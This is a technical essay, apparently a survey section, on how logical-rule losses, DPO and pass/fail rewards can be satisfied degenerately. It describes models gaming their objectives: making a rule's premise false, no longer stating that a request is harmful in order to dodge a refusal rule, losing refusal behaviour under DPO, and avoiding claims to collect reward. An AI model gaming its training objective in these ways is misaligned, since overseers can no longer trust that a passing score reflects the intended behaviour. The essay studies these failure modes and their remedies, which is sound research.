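Degenerate satisfaction produces this case. Suppose a turned 6 starts with its premise at 0.8 and its consequent at 0.1, and ε is 0.01. The loss is 0.72, so the hinge keeps the example, and training moves it along the usual path. By the time the loss drops below 0.01, the premise has fallen to about 0.02 and the consequent has risen to 0.59. From then on the hinge excludes the example, and the logic loss cannot bring the premise back up.

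A low loss is good evidence that the rule is irrelevant to an example in the addition task, where 99 in 100 premises are false, but it is not evidence of this in the digit-6 task, where the rule covers only images whose premise is true. He et al. acknowledge that identifying which examples to discount is still an open problem and compare it to learning from wrong labels.

### Stopping the gradient through the premise

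A more direct method is a stop-gradient, which treats a quantity as a constant so that training cannot change it to lower the loss. Applied to the premise of the Reichenbach formula, it sets the premise gradient to zero and leaves the consequent gradient at a. Lowering the premise would still reduce the loss, but the gradient no longer reflects this.

This works well when the network's premise score is correct. For a turned 6 at (0.95, 0.01), the premise stays at 0.95 and the consequent c rises towards 1. With sigmoid scores and the same unit of time as before, c reaches 0.5 after about 114 units and 0.9 after about 128. Under the ordinary Reichenbach formula, the premise fell to 0.1 within 40 units and c barely moved.

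The method fails when the network has the premise wrong, because it then teaches a false consequent. Compare two inputs that both start at (0.8, 0.1):

- A turned 6 gets 0.8 for "9", and the upright image gets 0.1 for "6". The premise is true.
- A grey pigeon gets 0.8 for "raven" and 0.1 for "black". The premise is false.

With a stop-gradient, both inputs end at (0.8, 1). That is right for the 6, but the network classifies the pigeon as a black raven. With the ordinary formula, both end at (0, 0.59), which corrects the "raven" score but makes the "9" score wrong. Since the two inputs have the same scores, no formula that uses only a and c can handle both correctly.

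Small errors in the premise also add up. In the invented batch, the 99 objects that are not ravens supply 85% of the push towards "black", although the premise is only 0.05 true for each. The Gödel formula also never changes the premise. It pushes harder on such objects than the Reichenbach formula with a stop-gradient, but it stops once the consequent is as true as the premise, while the Reichenbach formula continues until the consequent is fully true.

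One could apply the rule only where the premise scores above, say, 0.9. This would limit the errors to confident mistakes, but the network would learn nothing from a turned 6 that it does not already recognise as a 9.

A stop-gradient also does not freeze the premise completely, because an update that raises c can still raise or lower a through the shared parameters. But training no longer favours lowering a, the change that causes degenerate satisfaction.

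Neither experiment on the digit-6 task included a stop-gradient. The closest evidence comes from the 2019 experiment on photographs, where training with only the consequent gradient did slightly worse than training without rules. Most premises in that task were false, which put the method at a disadvantage.

### Learned weights on "not P" and "Q"

Li and colleagues start from the rule in the form "not P, or Q" and give each half its own penalty. In the simplest case these are a for "not P" and 1 - c for "Q". The loss is a weighted average of the two:

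loss = τ × a + (1 - τ) × (1 - c)

The weight τ lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.5. Training adjusts it together with the network to lower the loss, so weight shifts towards the half with the smaller penalty. The values τ and 1 - τ are called dual variables and are interpreted as a record of how the network satisfies the rule on a given input.

The premise gradient is τ and the consequent gradient is 1 - τ. In the Reichenbach formula, the consequent gradient shrinks as the premise falls. Here it stays above zero until τ reaches 1, even if the premise has already reached zero.

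The loss still has a minimum where the premise is false. According to Theorem 1 of Li and colleagues, once the weights have converged, the loss for an "or" equals the smallest of the penalties. For a rule, this is the smaller of a and 1 - c, which is zero whenever the premise is false. It equals one minus the truth value under the Kleene-Dienes formula, so if the weights adjusted instantly, the method would behave like that formula, and a turned 6 at (0.95, 0.01) would end at (0, 0.01).

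The method changes the period before the weights settle. If τ stayed at one half and training moved the scores directly, both penalties would fall at the same speed, and the turned 6 would have c = 0.96 by the time its premise reached zero. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly the weights settle relative to how quickly the network learns, and on anything else that holds one of the scores in place, such as labelled 9s that resemble turned 6s.

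An example from Li and colleagues shows the benefit of settling late on which part of a condition to satisfy. The condition is "v² is at most -1, or 3v is at least 2", and training starts at v = 0, where the penalties are 1 and 2. A method that lowers only the smaller penalty gets stuck, because v² cannot go below 0. If both penalties have equal weight, the second pushes v upwards until 3v reaches 2.

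The method also replaces the hand-chosen weight λ between the logic loss and the task loss with a scale learned from the average penalty in each batch. As violations become rarer, each remaining one gets more weight. This scales the antecedent and consequent gradients of an example equally, so it does not favour the consequent.

### Two opposite results for the same method

Li and colleagues reported an accuracy of 98.8% for this method on the digit-6 task, but that figure covers all ten digits. Takemura and Inoue found in 2026 that the method recognised 0% of the 6s. The table compares only figures that measure the same thing.

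| | Li and colleagues | Takemura and Inoue |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all digits | 98.8% | 83.5% |
| 6s recognised | 97.7% | 0% |
| Premise false on 6s | 49.7% | 96.9% |
| Premise false without the rule | 27.4% | 33.0% |
| Passes through the data | 60 | 5 |
| Batch size | 128 | 32 |
| Number of runs | 5 | 10 |

The two groups' results conflict on every measure. A faulty reimplementation is unlikely to be the cause, because Takemura and Inoue based their version on the first group's published code. Both groups also used similar small networks, the same optimiser and the same learning rate.

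The amount of training differs greatly. Five passes over 10,000 examples in batches of 32 make about 1,600 updates, while sixty passes over all 60,000 MNIST training images in batches of 128 would make about 28,000. A longer run gives the network more time to learn the shape of a 6 after the first easy gains, and the weights more time to move back towards "Q". Li and colleagues show the weights gradually approaching the intended values for the 6. Running the 2026 setup for 60 passes would test this explanation directly.

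The method failed in the same way when Takemura and Inoue hid the 9s instead, recognising none of them. It also made recognition of other digits worse. Its accuracy of 83.5% is about five points below that of the plain network, even though the plain network also missed all the 6s.

Even the successful result contains some degenerate satisfaction. The network made the premise false on 49.7% of the 6s, up from 27.4% without the rule. On almost all of these images it also answered "6" for the upright image, so it satisfied the rule in both ways. Equal weights would produce this result, because they push the premise down and the consequent up at the same time. Where the premise held, the network broke the rule on only about 2% of the images.

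On the USPS postal digits, the same network recognised 75.2% of the 6s. Its overall accuracy of 80.2% was close to the 82.1% of a network trained with all the labels. With labels for 2% of the data, the method also raised the share of arithmetic formulas that obeyed the rule about adjacent operators from 64.0% to 82.4%. That rule has no premise, so the gain is not evidence about degenerate satisfaction.

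### The matrix encoding

Takemura and Inoue write rules as rows of a matrix and add an artificial statement z, which signals a broken rule and should always stay false. The digit rule becomes "z is true if the turned image is a 9, the upright image is not a 6, and z is false". Training penalises any truth value of z above 0.

They do not write out the loss for a single rule, but it follows from their general equation:

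1. The three conditions have the truth values a, 1 - c and 1.
2. The encoding adds these up, subtracts 2 and replaces a negative result with 0. This gives a - c if a is larger than c, and 0 otherwise.
3. Cross-entropy with a target of 0 turns this into a loss of -log(1 - a + c) if a is larger than c, and 0 otherwise.

This loss is the negative logarithm of the Łukasiewicz implication, so a false premise still gives a loss of zero. The gradients for the premise and consequent are equal in size, and both vanish once the consequent's value c reaches the premise's value a. The table compares them with the gradients of semantic loss, which for this rule is the negative logarithm of the Reichenbach formula. In each row c is 0.01, with the downward push on the premise before the slash and the upward push on the consequent after it.

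| Premise a | Semantic loss | Matrix encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 16.6 / 16.0 | 16.7 / 16.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 / 0.1 | 1.1 / 1.1 |

The push on the premise is nearly the same with semantic loss and the matrix encoding. With semantic loss, the push on the consequent fades as the premise falls, but with the matrix encoding it stays equal to the push on the premise.

In the experiment, the matrix encoding recognised 92.3% of the hidden 6s, while semantic loss recognised none. But the matrix encoding also made the premise false on 77.7% of them, compared with 33.0% for the plain network. When the 9s were hidden instead, it recognised 65.6% of them and made the premise false on 97.9%, compared with 18.1% for the plain network. So the network trained with the matrix encoding mostly learned the missing digit but largely stopped recognising the turned one. On USPS,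 it recognised 42.4% of the hidden 6s and 19.4% of the hidden 9s.

Takemura and Inoue attribute the success to their encoding, which they say requires each statement to take a value close to 0 or 1, so that the network can satisfy the rule only by classifying the digit. Their equation does not support this, because the loss is also zero when both scores are 0.3, or when the premise is 0 and the network has learned nothing about the 6.

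The persistent push on the consequent is a more plausible cause, but it cannot be the whole explanation. With separate sigmoid scores, the Łukasiewicz formula takes a turned 6 from (0.95, 0.01) to about 0.03 on both scores, which would be a failure. Something outside the rule, possibly the labelled 9s, must have kept the premise high long enough for the consequent to rise towards it. The experiment does not separate these influences.

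The encoding is not generally better for training. On a task where the network learns digits from labelled sums, the encoding reached 88.5%, while using multiplication for "and" reached 91.7%. In that task the sum is a label, so the network has no premise to make false.

### Adding information about the premise

The methods so far use only the rule and the network's own scores, and with all of them a network can still reach zero loss by making the premise false. Removing that minimum requires further information. The table shows which scores (a, c) still give zero loss on an unlabelled example when each kind of information is added to the Reichenbach loss.

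| Added information | Scores with zero loss |
|---|---|
| None | (0, any value) and (any value, 1) |
| A label saying that the premise is true | (1, 1) |
| A requirement that the premise hold for at least one example | a = 1 on one example, with the premise still free to be 0 on the others |
| The converse rule | (0, 0) and (1, 1) |

**Labels for the premise.** If the premise is labelled true and trained with cross-entropy, the total loss on the example is -log a + λa(1 - c). This is infinite at a = 0, so a false premise no longer minimizes the loss. If λ is at most 1, the label always pushes the premise up at least as hard as the rule pushes it down.

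A larger λ can still push the premise down temporarily. With λ = 10 and c near 0, the label's upward push on the premise and the rule's downward push balance at a = 0.1. The rule also raises c, and once c passes 0.9, the label's push is stronger and the premise can return to 1. If training stops before then, the network is left rejecting a premise that was labelled true.

In the coloured-shapes example from He and colleagues, the network misclassified shapes despite their labels. The labels prevented solutions with a false premise from being minima of the total loss, but did not ensure that training reached a better solution. Labelled upright 9s also did not stop networks from rejecting turned 6s, so labelling some of the turned 6s would be safer.

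A second rule can require the premise to be true for at least one example. Van Krieken and colleagues used such a pair of rules in a task about digits that add up to 9. Under the first rule, two images that "sum to 9" must be a 0 and a 9, a 1 and an 8, and so on. A network could satisfy this rule by never reporting a sum of 9. The second rule prevented that by requiring every image to have a partner with which it sums to 9. In a batch of 64 images, the chance that any image actually lacked a partner was only about 1%.

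The product formula for "at least one" is one minus the product of all the values 1 - a, where a is the truth value of a premise. If every premise is 0, each one gets an upward push of 1, so rejecting all of them is no longer a minimum. But once one premise reaches 0.9, the push on each of the others is at most 0.1. In a batch of ten ravens, the requirement keeps about one from being rejected. It also doesn't specify which object must count as a raven, so a network could meet it by classifying a lump of coal as one, which also satisfies "all ravens are black".

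Accuracy on single digits was 96.1% with both rules and the product formulas, compared with 95.2% without rules. The consequent share was 13%, and 80% of the consequent gradient fell on pairs whose consequent was true. These figures are for the two rules together, so they do not show the effect of the requirement alone.

**The converse rule** for the digits is "if the upright image is a 6, the turned image is a 9". Adding it to the original rule gives a loss of a(1 - c) + c(1 - a). This penalises a network that recognises the 6 but rejects the turned 9, as DeepStochLog did with the hidden digit reversed. But a network that recognises neither digit still has a loss of zero.

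The slopes show that the dividing line is still a + c = 1, but adding the converse changes where training ends. From (0.6, 0.5), it now ends at (1, 1) instead of (0.33, 1), so the premise recovers completely. From (0.8, 0.1), it ends at (0, 0) instead of (0, 0.59), which is worse. The converse therefore removes the false-premise minimum only where something else, such as a label, keeps the consequent true, and nothing does that in the digit-6 task.

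The converse also has to be true, and many converses are not. For example, the converse of "all ravens are black" is false because lumps of coal are also black. He et al. tested Clark's completion, which collects all the rules with the same consequent and adds that the consequent holds only if one of their premises does. In the addition task, the result 06 can come from 0 + 6, 1 + 5 and five other sums. If the knowledge base lacks the rule for 2 + 4, the completed version wrongly implies that 2 + 4 cannot give 06. Accuracy with the completed rules fell as more of the original rules were removed. This remedy therefore needs a complete set of rules, but degenerate satisfaction was likely because the set was incomplete.

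## Logical losses and preference losses on language models

Developers also apply rules to language models, such as "if the request is harmful, refuse". Such a rule allows the same degenerate satisfaction if training can lower the loss by making the premise false. If the model cannot affect the premise, it can lower the loss only through the consequent.

### Three sources for one premise

The premise "the request is harmful" can come from three places:

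- (a) a person, or a separate classifier that training does not update, labels the request;
- (b) the model being trained gives its own probability that the request is harmful, and the gradient passes through that probability;
- (c) a program looks for the premise in the model's own text, for example for a sentence in its reasoning that calls the request harmful.

Suppose a model scores a harmful request 0.7 for "harmful" and refuses it with probability c = 0.2. If an outside label fixes the premise a at 1, the Reichenbach loss is 1 - c = 0.8, and only a higher probability of refusing can lower it. If a is instead the model's own score, the loss is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and a + c is 0.9, just below the dividing line of 1. If training moves the two scores directly, a falls to 0 and c stops rising at 0.61. The model then scores the request as harmless and still complies about two times in five.

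When a program reads the premise from the model's text, the model can satisfy the rule by no longer stating the premise, even though it may still recognise harmful requests as well as before. No gradient passes through a check on sampled text, so this kind of training needs rewards instead, but the model can still satisfy the rule in the same way.

An outside label closes the loophole but doesn't guarantee good behaviour. For example, if a classifier labels a harmless chemistry question as harmful, the model will learn to refuse it.

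Many rules for language models have a premise about the prompts, which the model cannot change. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common form for training models to be consistent, in which if the inputs are related in a certain way, the outputs must be related in a matching way. For sycophancy, the premise is that two prompts ask the same thing but reveal different user preferences, and the consequent is that the two answers mean the same thing.

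Even with a fixed premise, a model can still take a shortcut, because giving one vague answer to everything also makes this consequent true. Pres and colleagues warn of such "degenerate fixed points", including models so cautious that they never contradict themselves. They recommend combining consistency training with ordinary training that rewards helpful and specific answers, or limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point.

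They also propose rules that link a model's behaviour to its own description of that behaviour. The premise of a rule such as "if the model says it would refuse this request, it refuses" is the model's own output, so the model can satisfy the rule either by refusing or by no longer saying that it would. Pres and colleagues distinguish training that corrects the description from training that corrects the behaviour, but it is certain which one will change only if training holds the other constant.

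### Fine-tuning on facts and implications

In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) applied semantic loss to a language model's answers and called the resulting models LoCo-LMs. For the rule "if an albatross is a bird, it can fly", they asked the model whether an albatross is a bird and whether it can fly, and used its probabilities of answering "yes" as the truth values a and c.

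With the rule alone, the loss is -log(1 - a + ac), where a and c are the model's own probabilities for the premise and the conclusion. If the model gives 0.6 to "an albatross is a bird" and 0.3 to "an albatross can fly", the two add up to less than 1, so the loss pushes the premise down harder than it pushes the conclusion up, and training mainly teaches the model that an albatross is not a bird. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2024), an earlier version of the work, points out that the plain loss can make a model less factual, because the loss accepts a false premise as readily as a true one.

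Their remedy is to add the known truth value of the premise to the rule:

- If the premise is true, only "both true" satisfies the combined formula. The loss is -log(ac), or -log a - log c, which is ordinary training with the label "yes" on both questions.
- If the premise is false, the loss is -log(1 - a). This trains the model to answer "no" to the premise and puts no pressure on the consequent.

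Once the premise is known, the implication only determines which further questions get a label. This closes the loophole, but it requires a fact for every premise.

The experiments used BeliefBank, a collection of simple facts and general rules. The training part has 1,072 facts about 7 subjects, and the test part has 12,636 facts about 85 subjects. Calanzone and colleagues derived 14,005 specific training rules from 2,224 general ones. They trained Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. In the main test, the training data omitted facts that occur only as consequents, so the model had to infer them from the rules.

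The table gives results on the test facts. F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true facts that get a "yes", and equals 1 when both are 1. Self-consistency is one minus the conditional violation rate, so it counts only rules whose premise is true according to the model's answers.

| Training | F1, premises | F1, consequents | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
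| None | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Labels, no consequent-only facts | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| Logic loss, no consequent-only facts | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Labels, 10% of all facts | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Logic loss, 10% of all facts | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The main results do not include the number of premises that each model believed before and after training, so readers cannot directly check whether a model became consistent by believing less. Self-consistency scores are not a substitute for these counts, since the model in the second row still scored 0.72 when it answered "no" to almost everything, which it did because about 90% of the facts are false.

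The F1 for premises is the nearest substitute. A score of 0.79 requires the model to accept at least 65% of the true premises, so the logic loss did not make it reject most of them. The share it accepts could still have fallen, because the untrained model's F1 of 0.52 is compatible with any share from 35% to 100%.

The last two rows are less reassuring. With 10% of the facts, the logic loss gave higher self-consistency than labels alone, but the same score on consequents and a lower score on premises. The model could produce this pattern either by rejecting more true premises or by accepting more false ones.

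Calanzone and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Adding the known premises to the rules raised its F1 on facts from 0.27 to 0.98 and its self-consistency on implications from 0.45 to 0.99. But its consistency on negation fell from 0.34 to 0.01, meaning it gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time. It may have learned to ignore the word "not". A model can therefore satisfy the trained rules almost perfectly and still break a basic law of logic that the rules leave out. A version also trained on negation scored 0.82 on negation consistency, but only 0.75 on facts and 0.76 on implications.

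*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models still repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases when the prompt was negated, for instance answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. The paper's training objective requires a larger shift away from the original answer when the model was more confident in it. This reduced the failures with less damage to general abilities than standard fine-tuning. The inheritance test applies here too. Unless training holds the original confidence constant, the model could reduce the required shift by becoming less sure that Madrid is the capital.

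Other systems enforce consistency without training. ConCoRD, which the survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes, generates several candidate answers to each question and uses a solver to choose the combination that scores highest under the constraints. The solver can also satisfy an implication by choosing "no" for its premise, if that lowers the score less than changing the consequent would. ConCoRD doesn't change the model's parameters, so a wrong choice doesn't carry over to other questions.

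### A preference read as an implication

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a rater has chosen one and rejected the other. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal, 2024) shows how to write DPO and several similar losses as implications. The core formula is "if the rejected answer is acceptable, so is the chosen one", where "acceptable" means roughly that the model gives the answer a high enough probability.

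The premise is the model's own judgement, so by the inheritance test, training should be able to satisfy the formula by making the premise false. Richardson and colleagues note that making the rejected answer unacceptable satisfies the formula. This is usually desirable in preference training, but it is never desirable for a model to classify a real raven as something else.

These losses also differ from a plain implication in which cases they count. The simplest example is the core of CPO, a method related to DPO that uses only the model being trained. In the table, "for" marks a case that counts in favour of the preference, and "against" marks one that counts against it.

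| Rejected answer acceptable | Chosen answer acceptable | Plain implication | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | for and against |
| true | false | false | against |
| false | true | true | for |
| false | false | true | not counted |

Let a be the probability of the rejected answer and c that of the chosen one. The cases "for" add up to c and the cases "against" add up to a, so CPO's counterpart to the rule's truth value is c/(a + c). If both probabilities fall to a tenth of their original values, this ratio stays the same, so CPO neither rewards nor penalizes the drop. The plain implication, 1 - a + ac, gets closer to 1, so it rewards the model for making both answers less likely.

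Leaving out the "both false" case also makes training possible. Even a good long answer has a tiny probability, because the probabilities of its words are multiplied together. Without some adjustment for length, a and c are both close to zero, so the plain implication is almost fully true from the start and its consequent gradient, a, is almost zero. The ratio c/(a + c) still gives a useful signal when both values are tiny. Richardson and colleagues derive a loss from the plain implication and note that it has issues in practice.

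DPO adds a frozen reference model, usually the model from which training started. DPO's full formula is "if the reference model accepts the chosen answer and the trained model accepts the rejected one, then the reference model accepts the rejected answer and the trained model accepts the chosen one". Training cannot change which answers the reference model accepts, so it can change only whether the trained model accepts the rejected answer. Richardson and colleagues find the cases that DPO leaves out hard to justify from first principles. Their analysis describes what the losses reward, not how training proceeds, so it does not predict whether the chosen answer will gain or lose probability.

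### A loss that depends only on a ratio

Let x be the chosen answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model, and let y be the same quantity for the rejected answer. Both are 1 when training starts from the reference model. The DPO loss for one pair is:

loss = -log σ(β × log(x/y)) = log(1 + (y/x)^β)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, and the experimenter chooses β, which sets how strongly the loss responds to the ratio. Only x/y appears in the loss, so both answers can become less likely while the loss improves. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.20 and the rejected answer 0.10. With β = 1, three very different outcomes have the same loss:

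| Chosen | Rejected | All other answers | x | y | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (start) | 0.10 (start) | 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.18 |

In the last row, the chosen answer has lost half of its probability, and answers that no rater compared have gained 0.19.

With β = 1, the slopes of the formula give an upward push on x of y/(x(x + y)) and a downward push on y of 1/(x + y). The ratio of the first push to the second is y to x for any β. The two pushes are equal at the start, but at x = 0.5 and y = 0.1, the push on the chosen answer is a fifth of the push on the rejected one. As with the Reichenbach formula, the push on the consequent weakens as the premise becomes less true.

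If training moved x and y directly, x² + y² would stay constant. From the start at (1, 1), the rejected answer's probability would fall to zero and x would rise to √2, so the chosen answer's probability would rise from 0.20 to about 0.28. The loss itself therefore never lowers the chosen answer's probability. If that probability falls, it is because both answers depend on the same parameters.

### When the chosen answer loses probability

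This happens in practice. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The loss falls, but the chosen answers become less likely on average. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that both answers can lose probability in a model with 410 million parameters, even while the gap between them grows.

Razin and colleagues reduced the problem to one prompt and one-word answers. They trained three models on statements to agree or disagree with, using a different pair of words each time. The table shows the chosen word's probability before training and after its largest drop, averaged over ten prompts.

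| Model | Chosen over rejected | Before | After | Some words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |

In the third row, the change is harmless because the model mostly switched to another spelling of the same answer. In the first row, the model was trained to rank "No" above "Never", but its answer became "Yes".

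A hypothetical model with one adjustable number shows how this can happen. It places words on a scale of agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at -1 and "Never" at -2. Raising the number by 1 adds each word's position to its score before the softmax. Training can favour "No" over "Never" only by raising the number, which favours "Yes" even more. If the probabilities start at 0.85 for "No", 0.05 for "Never" and 0.10 for "Yes", raising the number by 2 changes them to about 0.13, 0.001 and 0.86. "No" is now about 126 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, and the DPO loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.13.

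Razin and colleagues prove a similar result for real models, which represent words with thousands of numbers. When the chosen and rejected answers are single words with similar representations, the chosen word tends to lose probability. The words that gain the most lie in the direction from the rejected word to the chosen one, which can have little to do with the chosen word's meaning.

The same effect can weaken safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and trained them with DPO to refuse more. For each request, they generated two answers from the model and labeled refusals as preferred over other answers. The refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on held-out requests.

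Every request in that experiment was unsafe, so training could not change the premise of the rule "if the request is harmful, refuse". The model nevertheless refused less often, because of the other implication, the one inside the preference loss.

For more than 70% of the requests, both answers in the pair were refusals. The premise "the rejected answer is acceptable" was true for these pairs, but training still pushed it towards false. This makes them the closest parallel to degenerate satisfaction. When the rejected answer is bad, lowering its probability is correct, and the only possible harm is to the chosen answer.

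The parallel is incomplete even for the refusal pairs. In the digit task, a false premise lets the network reach a low loss without learning the consequent. In DPO, the model can unlearn the consequent, and the probability moves to answers that do not appear in the loss. In both cases, the loss measures a relation between two outputs but does not fix their individual values.

### Similarity and its rivals

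The explanation with the most direct evidence is that the chosen and rejected answers are similar. Let S measure how strongly the chosen answer's log-probability responds to an update on that answer, R the same for the rejected answer, and O how much an update on one answer also changes the other's log-probability. One training step on a single pair then changes the chosen answer's log-probability in proportion to S - O and the rejected answer's in proportion to O - R.

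With S = 1, R = 4 and O = 1.5, the chosen answer falls by 0.5 and the rejected answer by 2.5, so the gap grows by 2. If the two answers respond equally strongly, O cannot exceed S and the chosen answer cannot fall. Displacement on a single pair therefore requires a large overlap and a rejected answer that responds more strongly than the chosen one.

Razin and colleagues derived a score of this form, called CHES, from the model's internal representations of the two answers. The score is the overlap between the two representations minus the chosen answer's overlap with itself. They sorted a large preference dataset by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of characters that differ between the answers did not predict the loss. Pairs with high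 scores often had a longer rejected answer, which adds more terms to the overlap.

Other researchers have proposed different causes:

- *The starting point.* *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument that the fall is inevitable. For answers drawn at random from the reference model, the average of log x equals minus the KL divergence, a measure of distance between two distributions that is never negative. Any change to the model therefore makes such answers less likely on average. But chosen answers are not a random draw, and the groups with low CHES scores show that they can gain.
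- *Squeezing.* The same work describes a finding that DPO drains probability from nearly all answers and moves it to the one the model already considered most likely. This concerns where the probability goes, so it is compatible with the similarity explanation.
- *Training conditions.* Earlier papers blamed limited model capacity, the number of examples or words, or the fine-tuning stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues found displacement with a single prompt and one-word answers, and also in models without that earlier stage. These conditions may make it worse, but they are not necessary.

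The harm from displacement depends on which responses gain the lost probability. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there. It is riskier in mathematics, where few answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier studies in which DPO tended to lower performance on mathematics and reasoning.

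### Holding the chosen answer in place

Unlike the digit task, preference data contain an example of the consequent in every pair. One can therefore add an ordinary task loss on the chosen answer, -α × log(probability of the chosen answer), where α sets its weight. This term penalizes a model that makes both answers unlikely.

In the calculation above, let w be the strength of the DPO push. The chosen answer's probability now changes in proportion to (w + α)S - wO. With S = 1 and O = 1.5, it rises if α is more than half of w. Since w shrinks as the gap between the answers grows, a fixed α becomes stronger relative to w during training.

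In the refusal experiment, adding this term prevented the drop in refusals. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used a similar term and reported little decline in the chosen answers, but did not test whether they would have declined without it.

Another approach ties the chosen answer to the reference model. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) presents SquaredPO, a loss that pulls a chosen answer's probability back up more strongly the further it has fallen. Of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass through the data, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. These percentages measure how persistent the decline is, not how many answers it affects or whether the model's final answers improve.

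Razin and colleagues got a larger rise in refusals by changing the data instead of the loss. They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. This mostly removed pairs with two refusals or two harmful answers and kept pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer, in which the rejected answer really was unacceptable. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more.

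## Rewards and commands whose premise the model can influence

Degenerate satisfaction can occur even when the rule has no gradient. In reinforcement learning, a model (the policy) produces outputs, a checker assigns each one a reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. The checker can be a program that returns only "pass" or "fail". If the policy can influence whether a rule's premise is true, it can get the reward by making the premise false.

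### The expected reward of a policy

Suppose the checker gives a reward of 1 when "if A then C" holds and 0 otherwise. Let a be the probability that the policy makes A true, and c the probability that C is true given A.

| Outcome | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A is false | 1 - a | 1 |
| A and C are both true | ac | 1 |
| A is true and C is false | a(1 - c) | 0 |

Adding up the two rewarded outcomes gives:

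expected reward = 1 - a + ac

This is the Reichenbach formula again, with the same slopes of 1 - c for the premise and a for the consequent. Since c is a conditional probability here, the formula holds without an independence assumption.

Training can follow these slopes without a gradient from the checker. It samples several outputs, then makes those whose rewards are above the average more likely and the others less likely. Averaged over many samples, these updates follow the gradient of the expected reward.

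Under the rule "every factual claim must be supported", an answer earns a reward of 1 if it makes no claim or a supported one, and 0 if it makes an unsupported one. A model that makes a claim in 80% of its answers and supports 60% of those claims therefore has an average reward of 0.68. Training reinforces making no claim as much as making a supported one, although only the supported claim helps the person who asked.

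If training changes the claim rate a and the accuracy c directly, and both are equally easy to change, a² - (1 - c)² stays at 0.48. Accuracy reaches 1 while the model still makes a claim in about 69% of its answers. If silence is instead nine times easier to learn than accuracy, the constant is a² - 9(1 - c)², which is -0.80, and the model stops making claims when its accuracy is only about 0.70. Training leads to silence instead of full accuracy when silence is more than four times easier to learn.

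With sigmoid scores and equal ease, the model makes a claim in 69% of answers when its accuracy reaches 90%, but in only 44% when its accuracy reaches 99%. The share of answers containing a claim falls more over the last few points of accuracy than over all the earlier ones.

Making no claims may well be much easier to learn than making correct ones. A single phrase such as "I don't know" fits every question, whereas the model has to learn each fact separately. Long answers strengthen the incentive to make no claims, because one unsupported claim fails the whole answer, while an answer with no claims always passes. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with five claims passes 77% of the time and one with twenty passes 36% of the time.

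Sampling can also block the loophole, because training can only reinforce outputs that the policy sometimes produces. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rewarding "I don't know" did not reduce false answers to open-ended questions, mainly because the model said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

### What happened to the claims

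*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a reward very close to the one in this example. A program retrieves web documents about the question, and a second language model checks whether they contradict the answer. The reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" earns 1.

In biographies written by Qwen3-8B, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model dropped about 16 claims per biography, nearly all of them wrong.

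On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the premise is "the model attempts an answer". The reported percentages imply the following changes:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted (a) | 92% | 45% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions (c) | 22% | 40% |
| Correct answers, of all questions | 20% | 18% |
| Wrong answers, of all questions | 71% | 27% |

Accuracy on attempted questions rose because the model stopped attempting the ones it would have got wrong, not because it learned the missing facts. When the prompt required it to guess, its accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% afterwards. Almost the entire gain in reward therefore came from making the premise false. Most of this vacuous satisfaction was appropriate, because a model that doesn't know the answer should say so. The degenerate part is the loss of about two correct answers per hundred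 questions.

This good result depended on restraints outside the reward. The training objective included a KL penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour. In one comparison, the model earned the reward with very short, uninformative answers when the penalty weight was 0.001, but not when it was 0.003. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training if a model lost more than 10% on any test of its general abilities. The experiment therefore doesn't show what training on the reward alone would have produced.

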